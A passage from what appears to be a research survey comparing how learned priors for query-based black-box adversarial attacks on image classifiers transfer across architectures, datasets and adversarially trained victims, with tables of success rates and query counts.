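Experiments often change several factors at once. On tiny-ImageNet, Du and colleagues attacked VGG19 and ResNet34, which are deeper versions of Meta Attack's source models. Their CIFAR-10 test was harder, because the victim was a ResNet18 and the source models included no residual network. Meta Attack's query saving over AutoZOOM was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on tiny-ImageNet, but its saving over Bandits was about the same on both, so these results don't clearly show whether the new architecture family reduced the saving. The datasets also differ in image size and number of classes.

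The table lists the source models and victims for seven learned priors. The last column gives the largest change between training and attack, though deciding which change is largest is partly a matter of judgement.

| Prior | Source models | Victims | Hardest change tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Attack | VGG13 and VGG16, with GoogLeNet or ResNet18 | ResNet18, VGG19, ResNet34 | new family and new dataset together |
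| ZO-LSTM | one classifier per dataset | the same classifier | new images |
| CG-Attack | three surrogates per victim, with other architectures | convolutional networks, some adversarially trained; later transformers | convolutional network to transformer |
| Simulator | 14 networks for CIFAR, 16 for TinyImageNet | residual networks, DenseNet-121, GDAS, defended ResNet-50s | adversarially trained model, with no ResNets among the sources |
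| Meta Square Attack | one adversarially trained ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | robust CIFAR and ImageNet models; undefended ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception v3 | new family and new dataset, robust to standard |
| MCG | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10), ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | convolutional networks, some adversarially trained; later transformers | convolutional network to transformer |
| RLAB | the victim itself | ResNet-50, VGG-16, Inception v3 | new images |

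### New families of convolutional network

Meta Attack's transfer between datasets is also a rough test of transfer to new architecture families. The network trained on CIFAR-10 had learned from VGGs but not residual networks, while the one trained on tiny-ImageNet had learned from both. The CIFAR-10 network needed 8% more queries than the tiny-ImageNet network on ResNet34 and 11% more on VGG19. In targeted attacks, the increases were 4% and 7%. Because the increase was no larger on ResNet34, the missing family had no visible effect on the query count, though fine-tuning on the victim may have hidden a difference in the original predictions.

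The victim's architecture also made little difference to MCG's results on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues trained the generator on a ResNet-18, and it reduced Square Attack's mean number of queries by 82% to 83% on all four victims, which were another residual network, a DenseNet, a VGG and a PyramidNet.

Changing the classes reduced the saving much more. When the victim had the same architecture, ResNet-18, but was trained on CIFAR-100, the saving fell to 54%, although Square Attack already needed only 104 queries on that victim, so there were fewer to save.

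The ImageNet results vary more, but not by architecture family. Starting from a ResNet-50 surrogate, MCG saved 56% of Square Attack's queries on ResNet-18 and WRN-50, 70% on VGG-16 and 41% on Inception v3. The largest saving was on VGG-16, even though it is not a residual network. Inception v3 also had the smallest saving on CIFAR-100, at 38%.

The perturbations used for pretraining can affect the success rate as much as the victim does. When the generator was pretrained on PGD's perturbations, its first attempt fooled Inception v3 on 26% of images. Yin and colleagues also pretrained it on perturbations from DI, an attack that randomly transforms the image at each step to make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate. The first attempt then succeeded on 50% of images, with the same surrogate and no further queries. A low success rate on a new architecture can therefore come from poor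 training examples as well as from a real difference between the networks.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

Song, Go and Jung (2026) provide the best test of learned priors on transformers in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*. They ran four earlier attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a limit of 100 queries per image. One of them, DifAttack, trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate the features that fool a classifier from those that determine the image's appearance. They also attacked two models with state-space layers, which process an image as a sequence and carry a summary from one part to the next. The table shows success rates in per cent.

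| Victim | Type | AdvFlow | DifAttack | CG-Attack | MCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 18.6 | 46.7 | 44.0 | 82.6 |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 5.8 | 17.2 | 22.2 | 49.4 |
| Swin | transformer | 4.1 | 23.9 | 19.5 | 23.8 |
| DeiT | transformer | 5.9 | 25.4 | 16.3 | 26.6 |
| Vision Mamba | state-space | 8.1 | 26.5 | 17.7 | 32.1 |
| MambaVision | state-space and transformer | 3.4 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 20.9 |

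The drop in MCG's success rate from 83% on ResNet-50 to 24% on Swin exaggerates the effect of architecture. MCG's usual ImageNet surrogate is a ResNet-50, and its successful attacks on the ResNet-50 victim averaged only 4.2 queries, so the victim may well have been the surrogate itself. The newer models also seem harder to fool in general. AdvFlow learns only from images and has no surrogate, but its success rate also fell by more than half on every newer model.

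ConvNeXt is a better point of comparison because it is a recent convolutional network. MCG succeeded on 49% of images against ConvNeXt and on 21% to 32% against the four models below it in the table. CG-Attack's success rate fell by a smaller proportion. DifAttack did at least as well against those four models as against ConvNeXt, although it also learns from a surrogate. In these results, only MCG clearly does worse against non-convolutional networks.

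Song and colleagues also tested finished adversarial images on other models. MCG's images fooled ResNet-50 on 38% to 41% of attempts, whether the attack had queried Swin, ConvNeXt or Vision Mamba. They fooled the transformer ViT on about 10% of attempts and DeiT on 5% to 7%. Images made by querying Swin fooled ResNet-50 more often than they fooled Swin itself (38% against 24%). The perturbations seem to have kept the generator's characteristics, changing little over 100 queries to a different kind of model.

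Part of this pattern comes from ResNet-50 being easier to fool. AdvFlow's images fooled it about three times as often as they fooled ViT or DeiT, while MCG's images fooled it four to seven times as often. But AdvFlow's rates were all below 8%, so a few images that the models already misclassified could change its ratio considerably.

To separate the effect of matching families from the strength of the source and the weakness of the victim, let $s_{ij}$ be the success rate of images made on a model of family $i$ against victims of family $j$, and suppose that

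$$s_{ij}=a_i+b_j+c\,[i=j].$$

Here $a_i$ is the effect of the source, $b_j$ is the effect of the victim, and $c$ is the gain when the two families match (the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise). With families A and B, the other terms cancel:

$$s_{AA}+s_{BB}-s_{AB}-s_{BA}=2c.$$

Song and colleagues report suitable numbers for a diffusion-based attack with full access to the source model. The averages below exclude attacks on the source model itself.

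| Images made on | ResNet-50, WRN-50 and Inception v3 | ViT and DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 75.8% | 75.5% |
| Swin | 52.5% | 61.0% |

The formula gives $2c = 8.8$, so matching the family adds about 4.4 percentage points. Using ConvNeXt instead of Swin as the source adds about 19 points, but some of that gain may come from larger changes to the images. On a scale where identical images score 1, the ConvNeXt images scored 0.63 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.75 for the Swin images.

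The labels "convolutional network" and "transformer" are also poor predictors of transfer between individual pairs of models. Images made on ConvNeXt fooled Swin more often (88%) than ResNet-50 (79%), and images made on Swin fooled ConvNeXt more often (67%) than DeiT (64%) or ViT (58%). ConvNeXt's designers borrowed many features from Swin, so models of similar design and age may share weaknesses even when only one uses convolutions. These are success rates for one unrestricted attack. An attacker who follows a surrogate's gradient would need to know the angle between the two models' gradients, which success rates don't measure.

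### A prior that has never seen a classifier

An attacker can avoid a mismatched surrogate by using a prior that was not learned from classifiers. Song and colleagues do this in their Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), which searches over written instructions for editing the image. In each round, a pretrained vision-language model proposes three edits, one to the background, one to the weather and one to the object's material or colour. An image editor carries them out, and the victim classifier scores each result.

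The language model receives the edit that came closest to fooling the victim classifier and proposes new edits based on it. The attack also combines promising instructions, keeping a combination only if it raises the margin. When an edited image fools the classifier, the language model checks that the main object is still present before the attack accepts the image.

ASA succeeded on 78% to 94% of images across six victim models, and convolutional networks were not consistently easier to attack. But its edits have no norm bound, and its images had an average similarity to the originals of about 0.8, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for MCG's. The 100-query limit also favors ASA over AdvFlow, which usually needs several hundred queries. The results show that this kind of prior works on several architectures, but not that it would beat MCG under the same limit on the size of the edits.

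Instructions from earlier attacks can also serve as a prior for new images. Song and colleagues applied each instruction, unchanged, to 50 new photographs of the same class, 21,500 in total. Instructions found by attacking Swin caused Swin to misclassify 37% of the photographs and ResNet-50 to misclassify 49%. Instructions found on ConvNeXt or Vision Mamba gave almost the same rates, so the choice of source model hardly mattered.

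These rates appear to include photographs that the victim misclassifies without any edit. Yin and colleagues report a 24% ordinary error rate for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which would account for about half of its 49% rate. A simpler version of ASA, with no guidance about the type of edit and no feedback from earlier attempts, reached 33% on ResNet-50. The full search therefore found instructions that are useful on new images, but their effect is much smaller than the headline rate.

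### From standard to adversarially trained models

Without its surrogate, P-RGF is an ordinary random search for the gradient, so comparing the two versions shows how much a standard surrogate helps in attacking a robust victim. Ma and colleagues ran both under an $\ell_\infty$ bound. On 11 undefended victims, the surrogate reduced the mean number of queries by 20% to 48%. On adversarially trained models, it raised the mean by 19% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on CIFAR-100, and lowered it by 3% on TinyImageNet. Success rates with and without the surrogate differed by less than half a percentage point on all three datasets. The standard surrogate was therefore almost no help against these robust victims, although P-RGF's regular checks kept it from doing much harm.

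The Simulator's results suggest that how a victim model was trained can matter more than its architecture family. Ma and colleagues removed the ResNets from the Simulator's training data, then tested it on defended models built on ResNet-50. The table compares it with Bandits on CIFAR-10, with the success rate and the mean queries per success in each cell.

| Defence | Simulator Attack | Bandits |
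|---|---|---|
| ComDefend, which cleans the image first | 54.9%, 433 | 44.7%, 786 |
| Feature Distillation, which also cleans the image | 60.8%, 391 | 55.2%, 832 |
| Prototype conformity loss, which trains the network to separate the classes | 78.2%, 641 | 84.0%, 776 |
| Adversarial training | 32.3%, 1,529 | 34.8%, 1,941 |

The Simulator Attack, which had not trained on ResNets, did better than Bandits on all three datasets against both defences that clean the input image. Against the two defences that change how the network learns, it had a lower success rate than Bandits on every dataset. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, Bandits also had a lower mean query count on all three adversarially trained models, with about 6,200 on CIFAR-100 compared with 6,900 for the Simulator Attack. There was no matching run with ResNets in the training data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much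 removing them hurt the attack.

MCG can make an attack on a robust model worse. On one adversarially trained ResNet-50, Yin and colleagues found that it lowered SignHunter's success rate from 88.2% to 86.5% and raised its mean query count from 931 to 1,058. On the same model, it raised NES's success rate from 15.7% to 22.4%, so a poorly matched starting point can still help a weak attack.

The attack's success also depends on which robust model it targets. In Song and colleagues' tests, MCG succeeded on 44% and 53% of the images against two older adversarially trained models, a higher rate than against either transformer. Those models had trained on adversarial examples made in a single step, which is a much weaker form of adversarial training than using multi-step examples.

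### Do priors that read only the search's progress transfer better?

Meta Square Attack's controllers receive only the query count and the recent success rate, while the networks in Meta Attack and MCG take the image as input. Different classifiers may respond to different patterns in the same image, so a network that has learned those patterns from one classifier could mislead an attack on another. But a rule such as "use smaller squares when few proposals succeed" might hold for any classifier. Yatsura and colleagues make a related argument about datasets, noting that the controllers' inputs are not specific to the data.

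The success rate depends only on whether each square raised the loss, not on how much, so these inputs would stay the same if the loss were replaced with any increasing function of it, such as a loss ten times as large. ZO-LSTM's inputs also track the progress of the search, but they depend on the size of the gradient estimates, which would be ten times as large on a victim with that loss. Inputs that track only the search's progress are therefore not enough, because they must also mean the same thing on different victims.

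Some experimental evidence supports this explanation. In targeted attacks, the controllers roughly halved the queries needed even on VGG-16 and Inception v3, which, unlike the source model, are not residual networks. Yatsura and colleagues suggest that more source models might improve transfer, but they found one sufficient.

The same results may have other explanations. The hand-made schedule was a poor fit for those targeted attacks, and Yatsura and colleagues say that the size of an improvement depends partly on how well the hand-made alternative suits the problem. The accept-or-reject rule also limits the damage a badly matched controller can do, whatever inputs it uses.

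A more serious problem for this explanation is that priors that take the image as input also did well on new convolutional families. MCG's saving on CIFAR-10 was the same on a VGG as on a residual network, and Meta Attack lost no more on ResNet34 than on VGG19. Among convolutional networks, then, there is little difference to explain. MCG did lose much of its effect on transformers, but the Meta Square Attack experiments didn't include any.

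The controllers might not transfer well to vision transformers. The squares they control suit the small sliding filters of a convolutional network, and a transformer that cuts the image into fixed patches may respond differently to a square's size and position. Yatsura and colleagues propose learning the squares' positions in future work. A position controller that takes the image as input could learn one network's weak spots and so depend more on that network's architecture.

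A direct test could use Square Attack for both priors, with MCG's generator providing the starting perturbation in one version and the controllers setting the squares in the other. The experimenter would train each prior once on convolutional networks and once on transformers, using the same images, and then attack new models from both families. All the models should have the same training data and a similar training procedure. For each pairing, let

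$$s_{ij}=\log\frac{\text{mean queries without the prior}}{\text{mean queries with the prior}},$$

with every failure counted as the full budget. The earlier formula then gives the benefit of a matching family, $c$, separately for each prior. If a prior cut queries by a factor of four on its own family and a factor of two on the other, $c$ would be $\log 2$, which means that a match doubles the saving. The explanation predicts a $c$ close to zero for the controllers and a clearly positive one for the generator.

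The test would need several victims per family, because a single unusual model such as Inception v3 could dominate an average. It would also need a hand-made schedule tuned separately for each family. Otherwise, the controllers could appear to transfer well only because the original schedule works poorly on transformers.

### Repairing a poor prior with queries

If an attacker's prior doesn't fit the victim model, the attacker can fine-tune it on that model's outputs during the attack. Du and colleagues argue that, with enough fine-tuning, even a network that starts with random weights eventually works like a meta-trained one. They say its early predictions are less accurate, so the attack makes larger changes to the image before the network improves.

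Their MNIST results give a rough estimate of how many extra queries this repair takes. Each correction measures 128 coordinates, so five steps with one correction take $2\times128+5=261$ queries. In untargeted attacks, the random network needed 618 more queries than the meta-trained one, or about 2.4 corrections. In targeted attacks, it needed 1,069 more, or about 4.1 corrections. The true difference is probably larger, because the means exclude the random network's failed attacks.

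A prior from the wrong dataset took far fewer queries to repair. Moving Meta Attack's network between CIFAR-10 and tiny-ImageNet added between 182 and 346 queries in untargeted attacks. A single correction on those datasets takes 1,000 queries, so on most images the transferred network can't have needed an extra one.

An attacker who starts without a prior needs far more queries on large images. On tiny-ImageNet, the attacker would have to measure about 1,560 random coordinates to match the adapted network's predictions at a single step. At two queries per coordinate, that takes about 3,100 queries, almost as many as Meta Attack's average for a whole attack. Fine-tuning can take fewer queries because the network applies what it learns from the measured pixels to all the others, but only if it has already learned something about how they are related.

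MCG's attacks on new architectures succeed more often when it can query the victim, even with a limit of 100 queries. In Song and colleagues' tests, images that MCG had made for the other two source models fooled Swin on about 6% of attempts. When MCG queried Swin itself, the rate rose to 24%. The rate rose from about 10% to 32% on Vision Mamba and from about 13% to 49% on ConvNeXt. Much of the improvement probably comes from the ordinary search that follows MCG's first perturbation, since updating the surrogate on the victim's outputs had done little to raise the first attempt's success rate.

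An attacker can instead train on a better-matched source model, which takes no queries to the victim. Most of Prior-OPT's gains on transformers came from using transformer or hybrid surrogates. Song and colleagues measured MCG's training time at 69,343 seconds, or about 19 hours. An attacker who knows or can guess the victim's architecture could train once for that long, rather than use extra queries on every image to correct a mismatched prior.
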